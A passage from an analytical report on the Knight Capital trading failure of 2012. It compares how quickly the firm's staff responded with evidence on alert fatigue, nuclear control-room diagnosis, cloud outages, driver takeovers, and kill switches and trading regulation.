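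Clinicians with more patients and visits were not clearly more likely to dismiss warnings, which counts against the idea that they do so simply because they are too busy. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders among 46 clinicians and found no steady decline in responses as the months passed. Earlier work they cite is mixed. In one study, responses to messages about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, but a review of several studies found no link between the number of warnings and the share overridden.

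These associations come from comparing different clinicians, so they can't prove that removing reminders would make the same person accept more. Repeated reminders may also deserve less attention because the clinician has already considered them. That does little to excuse Knight, because even if all 97 e-mails reported the same error, nobody had dealt with the first.

Newer clinical work has mostly found the same thing, with similar limits. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 warnings a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than ten. The study relied partly on self-reports and did not follow the nurses over time. The review also covers proposed remedies, including ranking warnings by severity and using machine learning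 to suppress those a clinician usually rejects. Researchers have shown at single sites that these remedies are feasible, but that does not establish that they protect patients.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, another review, found 48 studies of the effects of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

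*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews in which some hospital staff said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on them. Knight's staff may have been in the same position. The term "alert fatigue" suggests people worn down by messages they try to follow, but the SEC describes e-mails that staff generally did not review.

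The clinical figures probably overstate how much attention Knight's staff would have given the e-mails, because a reminder appears when the clinician opens the patient's record, while an e-mail can go unopened all morning.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, about five hours after a lightning storm disturbed the plant. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms among the reasons the operators responded less effectively.

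HSE lists problems besides the alarms. The operators' screens did not give them an overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. Engineers had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and people tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Because all these problems were present at once, a single accident cannot show how much of the poor response came from the alarms.

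Knight's e-mails arrived about 23 times more slowly than the alarms at Milford Haven, so the two cases are a poor match. At one e-mail every 55 seconds, anyone on the list had time to read them. The resemblance is closer after 9:30, when Knight's staff had a poor risk screen and tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. Even then, according to the known accounts, Knight's staff had too little clear information, whereas Texaco's operators had more alarms than they could read.

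### Alarm standards and rules for paging engineers

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws several rules from Milford Haven in its summary of the accident. A plant should document how the operator must respond to each alarm, and should limit the number of alarms to what one person can monitor effectively. It should also formally analyze the hazards of every modification, including emergency ones. Knight's rollback would have counted as an emergency modification.

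EEMUA 191, a British industry guide first published in 1999, advises that an operator should get no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that require a timely response. Knight's e-mails came at about 11 every ten minutes, so turning each into an alarm would have produced a small flood, even though they all concerned a single fault.

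These thresholds come mainly from control-room surveys and engineers' judgement. The laboratory results support limiting the number of alarms, but they don't show why the limit should be ten rather than five or 20.

Software companies reached similar rules from experience. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large computer services, warns that people who get too many pages (messages that interrupt the engineer on duty) start to skim or ignore them, and may miss one about a real problem. It recommends paging only for urgent problems that somebody can act on, since a person can react with urgency only a few times a day.

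The same chapter describes how the team running Bigtable, a Google database, got so many e-mail alerts and pages that it often missed the problems affecting users. The team switched off the e-mail alerts and temporarily loosened its performance target, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults. The case is useful, but it has no comparison team that kept its e-mail alerts.

The glossary of Google's handbook, published by O'Reilly, defines "alert" more broadly than the process industry defines "alarm". The definition covers tickets in a work queue, e-mails and pages. By that definition Knight did send its staff alerts on 1 August, but by e-mail, the weakest form. According to a footnote, people sometimes call e-mail alerts "alert spam" because recipients rarely read or act on them.

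Rabenstein (2016), in conference slides about monitoring at the music-streaming company SoundCloud, sorts messages by the response they need. Those that need immediate action go to a pager, those that someone must deal with eventually become tickets, and those useful only for diagnosis stay in logs or on dashboards. He puts a sad face next to e-mail as a place for tickets. He also recalls a SoundCloud outage that set off only one page. An internal review included the complaint that such a bad outage should have set off more pages, although one is enough to call an engineer.

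The evidence behind these rules varies a good deal:

| Rule | Support | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce false alarms | Bliss and colleagues; Manzey and colleagues | Experiments with students |
| Give people a quick way to check an alarm | Manzey and colleagues | Experiments with students |
| Make urgent alarms look or sound urgent | Bliss | Experiment, modest effect |
| Remove repeats | Ancker and colleagues | Association among clinicians |
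| Limit the total number | Ancker and colleagues; HSE | Association among clinicians, one accident |
| Set the limit at a particular rate | EEMUA 191; ISA-18.2 | Mainly professional consensus |
| Document a response to every alarm | IChemE; ISA-18.2 | Professional consensus |
| Interrupt people only for urgent problems | Google; Rabenstein | Professional consensus |

A rule based on consensus may still be right. A documented response, for instance, would be hard to test in a laboratory because researchers have to tell participants what to do anyway. But a firm that adopted the whole list could not use this research to estimate how much faster its staff would respond.

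### How well the findings fit Knight

Google's and Rabenstein's experience is the clearest basis for predicting that Knight's staff would leave the e-mails unread. The prediction depends only on Knight's use of group e-mail, so it holds whether or not earlier messages of this kind had been harmless.

The experiments on reliability firmly predict inaction only if staff had learned that BNET reject e-mails were usually harmless. Nobody has published how many of these e-mails Knight's systems sent before 1 August or how many mattered. If they had been rare and usually serious, the experiments would predict that someone responded.

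Nobody is known to have responded to any of the 97 messages, which is some evidence about how staff treated them. If 1 percent of rejects had been real warnings and staff had matched their responses to that rate, like most of Bliss's students, each person would have followed up one message in 100 and had a 62 percent chance of following up at least one of the 97. With five such people on the list, somebody would almost certainly have done so. The lack of any known response fits better with the students who ignored nearly everything, or with people who never looked. However, the calculation assumes that people decide separately about each message, and someone who dismisses the first of 97 identical e-mails will probably dismiss the others too.

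Workload may also have played a part, but the evidence is mixed. Manzey and colleagues found that it affected how students treated alarms, while Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients. On Kitchen Soap, John Allspaw imagines an engineer who is installing new software being told to watch the logs but "ignore the errors that are normally there", and to watch the error graphs, the servers and the network as well. Knight's engineers may have been similarly busy on 1 August, but no public account describes what the people on the mailing list were doing between 8:01 and 9:30.

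## Studies of how fast people diagnose faults and take over

After someone reads an alert, staff still have to find the faulty system, decide what to do and act. Nuclear engineers, software companies and driving researchers have estimated or measured how long this takes, and their figures range from about three seconds to more than three hours. People who already know what to do are at the fast end of that range, while those who must first find a cause can take far longer.

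### Ten minutes in a nuclear control room

Engineers have modelled the chance of human error as a function of time since at least 1969, when the US Air Force developed a technique for it, according to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out a draft method for nuclear plants. The final edition of 1983 contains a table of the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event a given time after getting a clear sign that something is wrong.

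| Minutes after the first clear sign | Chance of no diagnosis, standard estimate | Chance of no diagnosis, cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 20 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| 60 | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |
| About a day | 0.001 percent | 0.01 percent |

Analysts use the cautious column in a first pass to pick out events worth studying more closely. In both columns, "diagnosis" means identifying the likely cause well enough to know which systems to change. This is close to the definition of attribution used for Knight, but the handbook also counts any decision the crew has to make as part of diagnosis.

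The figures come largely from expert judgement, as their regular tenfold steps suggest, because plants have had too few serious accidents to show how often crews fail to understand one in time. Swain and Guttmann gave the standard figures for 10 to 30 minutes an uncertainty factor of 10, so the true value at ten minutes could plausibly be anything from 1 to 100 percent.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island suggests that the standard estimate is too optimistic when instruments mislead people. Operators took more than two hours to realise that a relief valve was stuck open, partly because a light on their panel wrongly suggested that it had closed. The standard estimate implies that a delay that long should occur in fewer than one case in 10,000.

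If Knight's staff had performed like the crews in the standard column, starting from the exchange's call at about 9:35, they would have had a 90 percent chance of identifying SMARS by 9:45 and a 99.9 percent chance by 10:05. Interpolating between the rows gives a chance of about one in 2,000 that they would still not have identified it by 10:15. These figures do not show that Knight's staff were exceptionally slow. The attempted rollback suggests that they suspected SMARS well before the end, and it also gave them a second problem to understand. The handbook allows about ten more minutes for a second event that closely follows the first.

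Unlike Knight's staff, nuclear crews also practised accidents in simulators and had written procedures for responding to them. Kelly and Boring summarise the problems that 40 inspection teams identified at US nuclear plants. The teams cited management and organisation in 83 percent of cases and procedures in 65 percent, but workload in only 10 percent. Those figures support the SEC's emphasis on Knight's missing procedures, although they cover the causes of incidents as well as the responses to them.

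### Shutting the reactor down first

Nuclear plant designers automate the first response to an accident so that safety does not depend on operators understanding it in the first minutes. When pressure, power or another measurement leaves its permitted range, automatic systems shut down the reactor within seconds and start emergency cooling if needed. Safety rules commonly require designers to assume that operators do nothing for the first 10 to 30 minutes, so any action needed sooner has to be automatic. The period depends on the country and the type of accident, and Germany uses 30 minutes.

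Operators of a nuclear plant can act earlier, but the plant should be safe if they don't. After Three Mile Island, plants also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that crews could respond before identifying the accident. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) describes how designers can decide which functions to give to people and which to automate.

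Simulator tests gave some support to time allowances of this kind. Researchers working for the NRC ran ten exercises with 24 groups of operators from three utilities and used a computer to record response times. These generally fell within the intervals in a draft American design standard. The results were preliminary, and the operators knew they were in an exercise, so crews at a real plant might have been slower to believe what they saw.

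A trading firm could follow the nuclear industry's example by having its system stop automatically before engineers diagnose the fault. Knight's engineers diagnosed SMARS while it was still trading, whereas a nuclear crew usually diagnoses a reactor that has already shut down. The reactor still produces heat, so the crew's work remains urgent, but the automatic shutdown has removed the fastest-growing part of the danger.

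### Google's ten minutes to the cause and 30 more to the switch

Software companies face a problem more like Knight's, and some publish detailed timelines of their outages. On 12 June 2025, much of Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other businesses, began rejecting customers' requests. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report.

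The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google had added new code to it on 29 May, one region at a time. Like Knight's staged installation, this rollout did not expose the fault, because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change. On 12 June a policy change with blank fields spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it read them.

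Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. When they released the code, they had built in a "red button" to turn off the part that was now failing. However, the button was not ready to use until about 25 minutes after the failure began, and they finished applying it everywhere at about 40 minutes. They therefore spent about three-quarters of that time acting on the cause after they had found it.

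Customers were affected for longer than the 40 minutes Google took to remove the cause. In a shorter report the next day, Google (2025) said that every region except one recovered in two hours and that the whole incident lasted three. In the slowest region, the crashed programs restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed, so engineers had to hold some of them back. GitLab used Google Cloud, and its *Incident Review* records services beginning to recover at around 19:55 UTC, just over two hours after the start time Google gave, which is consistent with the longer recovery time.

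TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* says Google "boasted" about its response times. Google has an interest in showing a quick response, and nobody outside the company can check the ten-minute diagnosis. But the same report also includes unflattering details, such as the missing error handling and a delay of about an hour in telling customers.

### Cloudflare's wrong first diagnosis

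Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, took much longer to find a similar fault on 18 November 2025. A database change made a query return duplicate entries. The query produced a configuration file for the software that distinguishes people from automated visitors, and the duplicates pushed the file past a fixed limit in that software. The software crashed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors to many websites got error pages.

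Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its outage the same day. Errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC according to the timeline, or 11:20 according to the text above it. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and an engineer began investigating a minute later. The team was not confident that the configuration file was the cause until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors.

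Two signs wrongly led the engineers to suspect an attack meant to flood the network with traffic. First, the network sometimes recovered briefly, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database had the new settings, so a good file sometimes replaced a bad one. Then Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate equipment, failed by coincidence and looked like a second target. The team also spent part of the time trying to repair Workers KV, a data-storage service that was failing only because it depended on the crashed software.

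Cloudflare stopped most of the harm at 14:30 by distributing an older version of the file, and all services were normal by 17:06. The table compares the main times with Knight's.

| | Noticed | Cause or faulty system found | Cause removed or trading stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Within 2 minutes | Within 10 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |
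| Knight, August 2012 | Within 5 minutes of the open | Not published | About 45 minutes |

Knight was not slow by this standard. Its staff took about as long as Google's and a quarter as long as Cloudflare's, and had far fewer engineers. If Knight had taken three hours, as Cloudflare did, and kept losing money at its average rate, it would have lost about $1.9 billion, more than its $1.5 billion of shareholders' equity on 30 June.

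The comparison favors Knight in one respect, because its task was easier. Knight only had to stop a running system, while Google and Cloudflare needed a working repair to restore a broken service. Google also had to make its change around the world, whereas SMARS ran on eight servers.

Cloudflare's engineers reduced the harm before they knew the cause. At 13:05, 32 minutes before the diagnosis, they made Workers KV and a login service bypass the current version of the failing software and use an older one. The older version had the same weakness but did less damage in those services. Knight rolled back its software for similar reasons, but its older version did more damage than the new one. Neither team could have known from the symptoms alone whether an older version would do less damage.

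These are two of many outages, and companies may publish more about unusual ones. Another Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, lasted only about 25 minutes. It also began with a repair, when engineers changed the configuration to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw.

### Three seconds to take over a car

Driving experiments measure the time people need to take control separately from the time they need to find a fault. A volunteer rides in a self-driving car or simulator, often while reading or using a phone, and then has to take over, usually after a warning. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, in which drivers took roughly three seconds on average to take over.

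*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, after an audible or vibrating warning, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away at another task. The paper found no consistent effect of age. Studies with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so a design that slows the typical person probably slows some people a great deal.

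Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that averages hide individuals who took much longer, and that collisions happen among these outliers. The analysis also measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well they then drove, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane counts as fast.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and associates takeover alerts with a 65 percent reduction in takeover time. A takeover that took six seconds without an alert would take about two seconds with an alert.

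Unlike Knight's staff, a driver gets the warning and controls the brake, can see the danger through the windscreen, and can sensibly respond to most dangers by braking. At Knight, the managers who saw the positions could not stop the router themselves. The driving results are therefore weak evidence of how fast Knight's staff should have found the fault, but they show how little time the final step can take when one person has both the warning and the control. Even a response ten times slower than the average driver's, about 30 seconds after the open, would have cost Knight only about $5 million at the average rate of loss.

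### Bainbridge on the tasks that automation leaves behind

Experience with earlier takeovers helped drivers, but people who oversee reliable machines get little of it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this lack of practice and argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operators rather than solve them.

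Her argument starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer is also a person, and makes mistakes that stay in the system. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes her as calling "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These include taking over when the automation fails. It tends to fail in unusual cases, so the operator gets the hardest part of the job. Because the machine does the ordinary work, the operator's skills fade from lack of use before they are needed.

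Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster or better at them than people, a person cannot check each decision as it happens. In her view, the operator can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

Much of this fits Knight, where traders still handled the unusual orders, managers judged the router by total positions on PMON, and the people who changed and installed the software made the errors. A later journal article with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, makes the general point that removing operators from a system does not remove human error, because people remain part of the system in other roles.

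It is less certain that Knight's engineers were out of practice. They presumably dealt with faults regularly, but nobody has published whether they had ever disconnected SMARS during trading hours. Bainbridge's paper was an argument without an experiment, and it gave no estimate of how much slower an unpractised operator would be. Drivers who had taken over before responded better, which supports her point about practice, but they had done so only minutes earlier. Nuclear plants have acted on the same concern by regularly sending crews back to simulators.

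Some specialists think the usual remedies for human error overlook how much people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues, in reply to Bainbridge, that her field tends to treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, even though few of the field's solutions would succeed without people's ability to adapt. John Allspaw makes a similar argument in defending improvisation at Knight. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, so if its own engineers eventually stopped the router, they must have improvised that as well as the rollback. These arguments are a good reason to keep skilled people available, but having them available does not make them respond any faster.

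### Price swings that end within a second and a half

Practice and better tools cannot help with a failure that ends before anyone can react. The best evidence that such failures are common comes from a 2013 study of stock prices by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues. They counted cases in which a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by at least 0.8 percent in less than 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* reports that they found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011. That period had about 1,280 trading days, so the average was more than 14 per day, not almost one, as *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) states.

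ScienceBlog's *Too fast for humans* compares these events with human reaction times. People need about a second to react to danger, and a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to recognise that she is in trouble. Even a person watching the right share, ready to press a button, would therefore miss the shorter events. Johnson and colleagues also found that events became more common as their duration fell below human response times.

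Johnson attributed the swings to groups of trading programs. He argued that few strategies are simple enough to run in under a second, so many programs use the same one and act together like a mob. The Register's *Robot bankers crippled the global financial system* (2013) notes that the researchers had no access to confidential exchange data. They could see the prices but not who had traded, so they inferred the mob behaviour from a mathematical model.

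Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) give a different explanation in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. Using nearly the same definition, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US shares. They think many begin when traders cancel their standing offers and leave a gap in the available prices. An ordinary order can then push the price across the gap. Human traders can also cancel offers and send orders, so such an event does not require many machines acting together. In 2007 and 2008, 60 percent of the events each began with a single large order.

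The rise between 2014 and 2021 is weak evidence of a trend. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares during a wave of speculative buying. The two samples also share only 81 companies. But the finding on duration seems solid. When Henrichs and colleagues extended the time limit from 1.5 to 2 seconds, they found only 7 to 11 percent more events, so most were over within 1.5 seconds.

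Nobody can intervene in an event like that, whichever explanation is right, but most such events do little damage. Someone who sold 1,000 shares of a $50 stock just after it fell 0.8 percent would lose $400 compared with selling just before. A loss of that size does not justify assigning someone to watch for it.

### Knight's orders and Knight's loss

For each customer's order, Knight's unwanted trades came about a seventh of a second apart on average, so no human could have caught any single one.

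The loss was different because it accumulated. In 1.5 seconds at the average pace, Knight made about 2,220 trades and lost about $250,000. Losing $457.6 million took 1,800 consecutive intervals of that length, and stopping after any of them would have prevented further losses. People were too slow to prevent the error, but they could, at least in principle, have stopped the trading soon enough to avoid most of the loss.

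How much of Knight's position staff could have prevented depended on how fast it was growing. SMARS would have reached the final $6.65 billion in seven and a half minutes if it had built the position at the rate Infinium bought oil futures in 2010, about $15 million a second. Staff who needed five minutes just to notice the problem would have prevented only about a third of the position.

The two simpler models of the loss give a rough estimate of how long Knight's staff had to respond. If Knight could have absorbed $50 million without frightening its customers and lenders, its staff had about five minutes from the open if the loss grew at a constant rate, or about 15 if it grew with the square of the time. The table applies response times from other fields to Knight's failure.

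| Response at Knight | Router stopped | Loss, even rate | Loss, square of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm, then a response ten times slower than a driver's | 30 seconds after the open | $5 million | Under $0.1 million |
| Five minutes to notice, one to disconnect SMARS | 9:36 | $61 million | $8 million |
| The cause found as fast as at Google, then an instant stop | 9:40 | $102 million | $23 million |
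| Five minutes to notice, ten to diagnose like a nuclear crew, then an instant stop | 9:45 | $153 million | $51 million |
| The cause found and removed as fast as at Google | 10:10 | $407 million | $362 million |

A nuclear crew in the fourth row would still have a one in ten chance of not having found the cause. Even good diagnosis would probably have taken most or all of the time Knight had, and the 30 minutes Google took to apply a switch it had built in advance would have used up any that remained. In the first two rows, nobody looks for the cause until the router has stopped.

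## Kill switches and automatic limits after 2012

An automatic limit can stop a faulty system before anyone looks for the cause, but its designers must decide in advance what it will measure. With such a limit, Knight might have lost almost nothing or as much as $60 million, depending on the measure.

### What each kind of stop would have caught

The table compares five kinds of stop. The times are rough estimates that depend on where Knight would have set each limit.

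| Stop | What it measures | When it would have stopped Knight | What a false stop interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output check | Child orders against their parent order | At the first surplus child order | One customer's order |
| Order-rate limit on SMARS | Orders or executions per second | Within about a minute of the open | Everything sent through SMARS, about a tenth of Knight's business |
| Exchange cut-off | One broker's activity on one exchange | About three minutes after the open, on that exchange only | All the broker's trading on that exchange |
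| Firm-wide capital limit | The firm's total positions and outstanding orders | Six to 11 minutes after the open | The whole firm |
| Manual kill switch | Nothing, because a person decides | Whenever someone used it | Whatever it disconnects |

The output check is the most precise. The SEC gives it as an example of a control that SMARS lacked. Suppose a parent order is for Q shares, the router has already bought E, and child orders for another W shares are waiting at exchanges. The check releases a new child order for n shares only if

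E + W + n ≤ Q.

In the earlier example of a 1,000-share order, the check would allow ten child orders of 100 shares and block the eleventh. It would need its own count of executions, because a check that used the counter Knight moved in 2005 would have failed when that counter did. The check catches only errors made inside the router. Citigroup's 2022 order was already wrong when it reached the program that split it up, so the child orders would have matched it and passed.

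A rate limit works without information about customers' orders. SMARS handled about a tenth of Knight's trades, or roughly 17 a second on an average day. That morning's volume figures suggest that the unwanted executions came at 70 to 100 a second in the first minute and several hundred a second by the third. A limit of 170 a second, ten times the router's normal pace, would have stopped the router about a minute after the open, with a loss of less than $1 million. But trading is also heavy at the open and after major news, when customers most want to trade. Goldman's blocks in 2013 were rate limits, and an employee kept lifting them.

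An exchange can apply a similar limit to each broker. If exchanges had set the limit at five times Knight's normal trading pace, they would have cut the firm off about three minutes after the open. But each exchange could block only the orders it received, and SMARS might have sent the rest elsewhere.

A firm-wide capital limit would have been slower, because Knight's ordinary positions were so large. Knight's gross positions were usually $4.1 billion, so under a $5 billion limit the router could have added $900 million before the software intervened, losing between $8 million and $62 million. Staff who noticed the fault after five minutes and disconnected SMARS a minute later would have done about as well. A limit on the net position might never have stopped the router, because Knight's purchases and short sales largely offset each other.

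### The roundtable of October 2012

Kill switches were the main topic of the SEC's *Roundtable on Technology and Trading* (2012), held on 2 October, two months after Knight's loss. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012) notes that the exchange operator BATS had also run into trouble that year during its own share offering, as had Nasdaq on Facebook's first day of trading. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, everyone on the panel about responding to errors supported kill switches but disagreed on how to build them.

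They disagreed mainly about whether a person should decide. A comment letter sent to the SEC a week earlier argued that manual intervention would never be quick enough, because people take at least two seconds to understand and react, and a trading firm can send tens or even hundreds of thousands of orders in that time. David Lauer, the former high-speed trader who had been surprised by Knight's delay, spoke at the roundtable and took a similar view. In WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*, he says that humans cannot monitor such complex systems and that computers should monitor computers.

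The letter was right about failures as brief as Infinium's three-second burst of orders, but too pessimistic about Knight. At the average rate of loss, a two-second delay would have cost Knight about $340,000, which it could easily have afforded, but its staff took hundreds of times longer.

Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer at the broker TD Ameritrade, told the roundtable that in some cases market makers and exchanges should have a "human discussion" about unusual trading before anyone cut a firm off. He said an automated switch that disconnected his firm would destabilise the market it was meant to protect. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market "Kill Switch" Dominates SEC Roundtable* also reports his argument that automated switches could do more harm than manual ones because they are as likely to malfunction as any other software.

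Infinium's experience partly supports Steinberg, since several of its automatic safeguards failed at once. But they failed by letting orders through, whereas he was worried about switches that fire when they shouldn't. A safeguard that fails to fire leaves a firm no worse off than if it had none, unless people take more risks because they trust it.

The New York Stock Exchange also called Knight repeatedly. These calls were something like the discussion Steinberg wanted, but nobody had set a deadline for ending them.

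Steinberg's employer, TD Ameritrade (2012), had explained its reluctance in a letter the day before the roundtable. It could already disconnect its order routing if it decided to, but it was wary of switches that cut all connections, because a firm that used one would have no chance of recovering within a reasonable time. The switch might end the immediate losses, but the harm to the firm's reputation could be far greater, so staff would probably be very reluctant to use it. TD Ameritrade concluded that such a switch wasn't worth its cost. But staff reluctance is also an argument for automation, because a manual switch doesn't help if staff won't use it.

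Jamil Nazarali of Citadel, a large trading firm, wanted each firm to have its own manual switch. He suggested that exchanges provide a separate connection or web page through which a firm could quickly cancel its open orders. Such a switch would still work if the firm's own systems had failed, but to help Knight much, it would also have had to refuse new orders, because Power Peg kept sending them.

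SEC chair Mary Schapiro objected when a speaker called the decision to stop trading a "commercial" one for the firm, saying it also concerned the integrity of the market and the public's confidence in it. The Knight case supports her, because other investors traded at prices that Knight's orders had distorted. A firm that considers only its own losses will wait longer to stop than is best for the market as a whole.

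Schapiro also asked whether a "blunter but simpler" switch might be better than an elaborate one. SIFMA reports that the panelists agreed that simplicity was valuable but wanted several layers and thresholds, and time for a firm to explain itself before a switch fired. Elizabeth King of the trading firm GETCO likewise favoured overlapping controls, and wanted exchanges to have clear procedures for notifying and disconnecting a firm.

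An exchange could reconcile these positions by calling the firm at a low threshold and disconnecting it automatically at a higher one, or after five minutes without a satisfactory explanation. If every exchange had given Knight five minutes from the first call at 9:35, the trading would have ended at 9:40, with a loss of between $23 million and $102 million. That is still a large loss, so a firm would want tighter limits of its own.

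### The penalty and the American rules

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay the SEC $12 million, about as much as it had lost every 71 seconds during the failure. The SEC treated the lack of automatic limits and the lack of guidance for staff as separate violations of the Market Access Rule. It also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its limits, its guidance for staff and how it installed software.

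The SEC found that some of Knight's existing limits were inadequate. For example, several trading groups had position limits that did not count orders that had not yet traded. Knight never considered in its reviews whether SMARS might malfunction. Staff also disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or just to confirm that it existed.

The chief executive's annual certification had a similar flaw. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements before him. Since they all believed that Knight complied, better wording would probably not have exposed the missing limits.

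Markets Media reported that two exchanges, Direct Edge and Bats, had built automated and manual kill switches into their order-matching software, possibly in the hope of avoiding stricter legislation. Progress was evidently incomplete. Markets Media's *Kill Switches Stir Controversy* reports that a technical failure halted trading in Nasdaq-listed shares on 22 August 2013 and that Mary Jo White, by then the SEC's chair, called on exchanges to implement kill switches. The article warns that the term "kill switch" can oversimplify the problem and distract from its causes.

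Futures markets had the same debate about where to put the kill switch. Markets Media's *Futures Industry Responds CFTC Concept Release* reports that every futures broker that answered an industry survey had a kill switch or another way to stop orders. Citadel argued that trading platforms were best placed to monitor activity because they receive orders from so many firms. They are best placed to detect disturbances across the market, but they can't tell whether a customer wants the shares.

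In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some large private trading venues to test their systems, correct serious problems promptly and report them to the SEC. It would not have covered Knight's router, because it does not apply to ordinary brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. For a firm like Knight, the main American requirement is therefore still the Market Access Rule, which was already in force when the router failed.

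### Europe's five-second alerts

According to The Regulatory Review, the European Parliament was also considering slowing trading in 2012 with a minimum wait of half a second, which supporters said would allow time to stop a faulty algorithm. Half a second is too short for a person to do that, and the final legislation left the proposal out.

Instead, the EU specified the controls that firms must have. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to firms whose software determines how they trade. It is more detailed than the American rule, and several of its requirements match gaps at Knight:

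- A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.
- Software must limit the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages. It must also block orders that would breach the firm's own risk limits.
- After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
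- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event concerned.
- Exchanges and regulators must always be able to reach the people monitoring the trading. The firm must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

The requirement to trace orders would have removed much of the attribution problem by letting Knight's staff look up the source of the bad orders. The limit on repeated executions could have worked faster. With a limit of 50 executions per parent order, the average parent order would have reached it in about seven seconds, but RTS 6 lets each firm choose the number.

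At its average pace, SMARS made about 7,400 executions and lost roughly $850,000 every five seconds. An alert within the five seconds set by RTS 6 would have come early enough, but that deadline covers only the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner" and the firm must act "as soon as possible", but RTS 6 sets no time limit for either. Most of Knight's delay on the morning of its failure was in the human part of the response.

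RTS 6 makes it harder for staff to override a block. An employee can release a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. Under this procedure, Goldman's employee could not have lifted the blocks on his own authority.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The articles on kill functions, limits and alerts were still in force there in February 2026.

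### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many firms applied them on an internal server, so an order that breached a control could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses mostly concerned people. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not fully understand how the controls worked. Some firms had no formal written procedure for deploying algorithms, and the group responsible for SMARS at Knight had also lacked one. The FCA required two of the firms to give formal assurances of improvement, known as attestations, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

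These results are encouraging about automatic limits but provide little evidence about response time. The FCA worked from the firms' self-assessments, validation reports, data and meetings, and did not publish how quickly any firm could use its kill function. The sample also left out brokers that mainly handle customers' orders, and those brokers have more to lose from a false stop.

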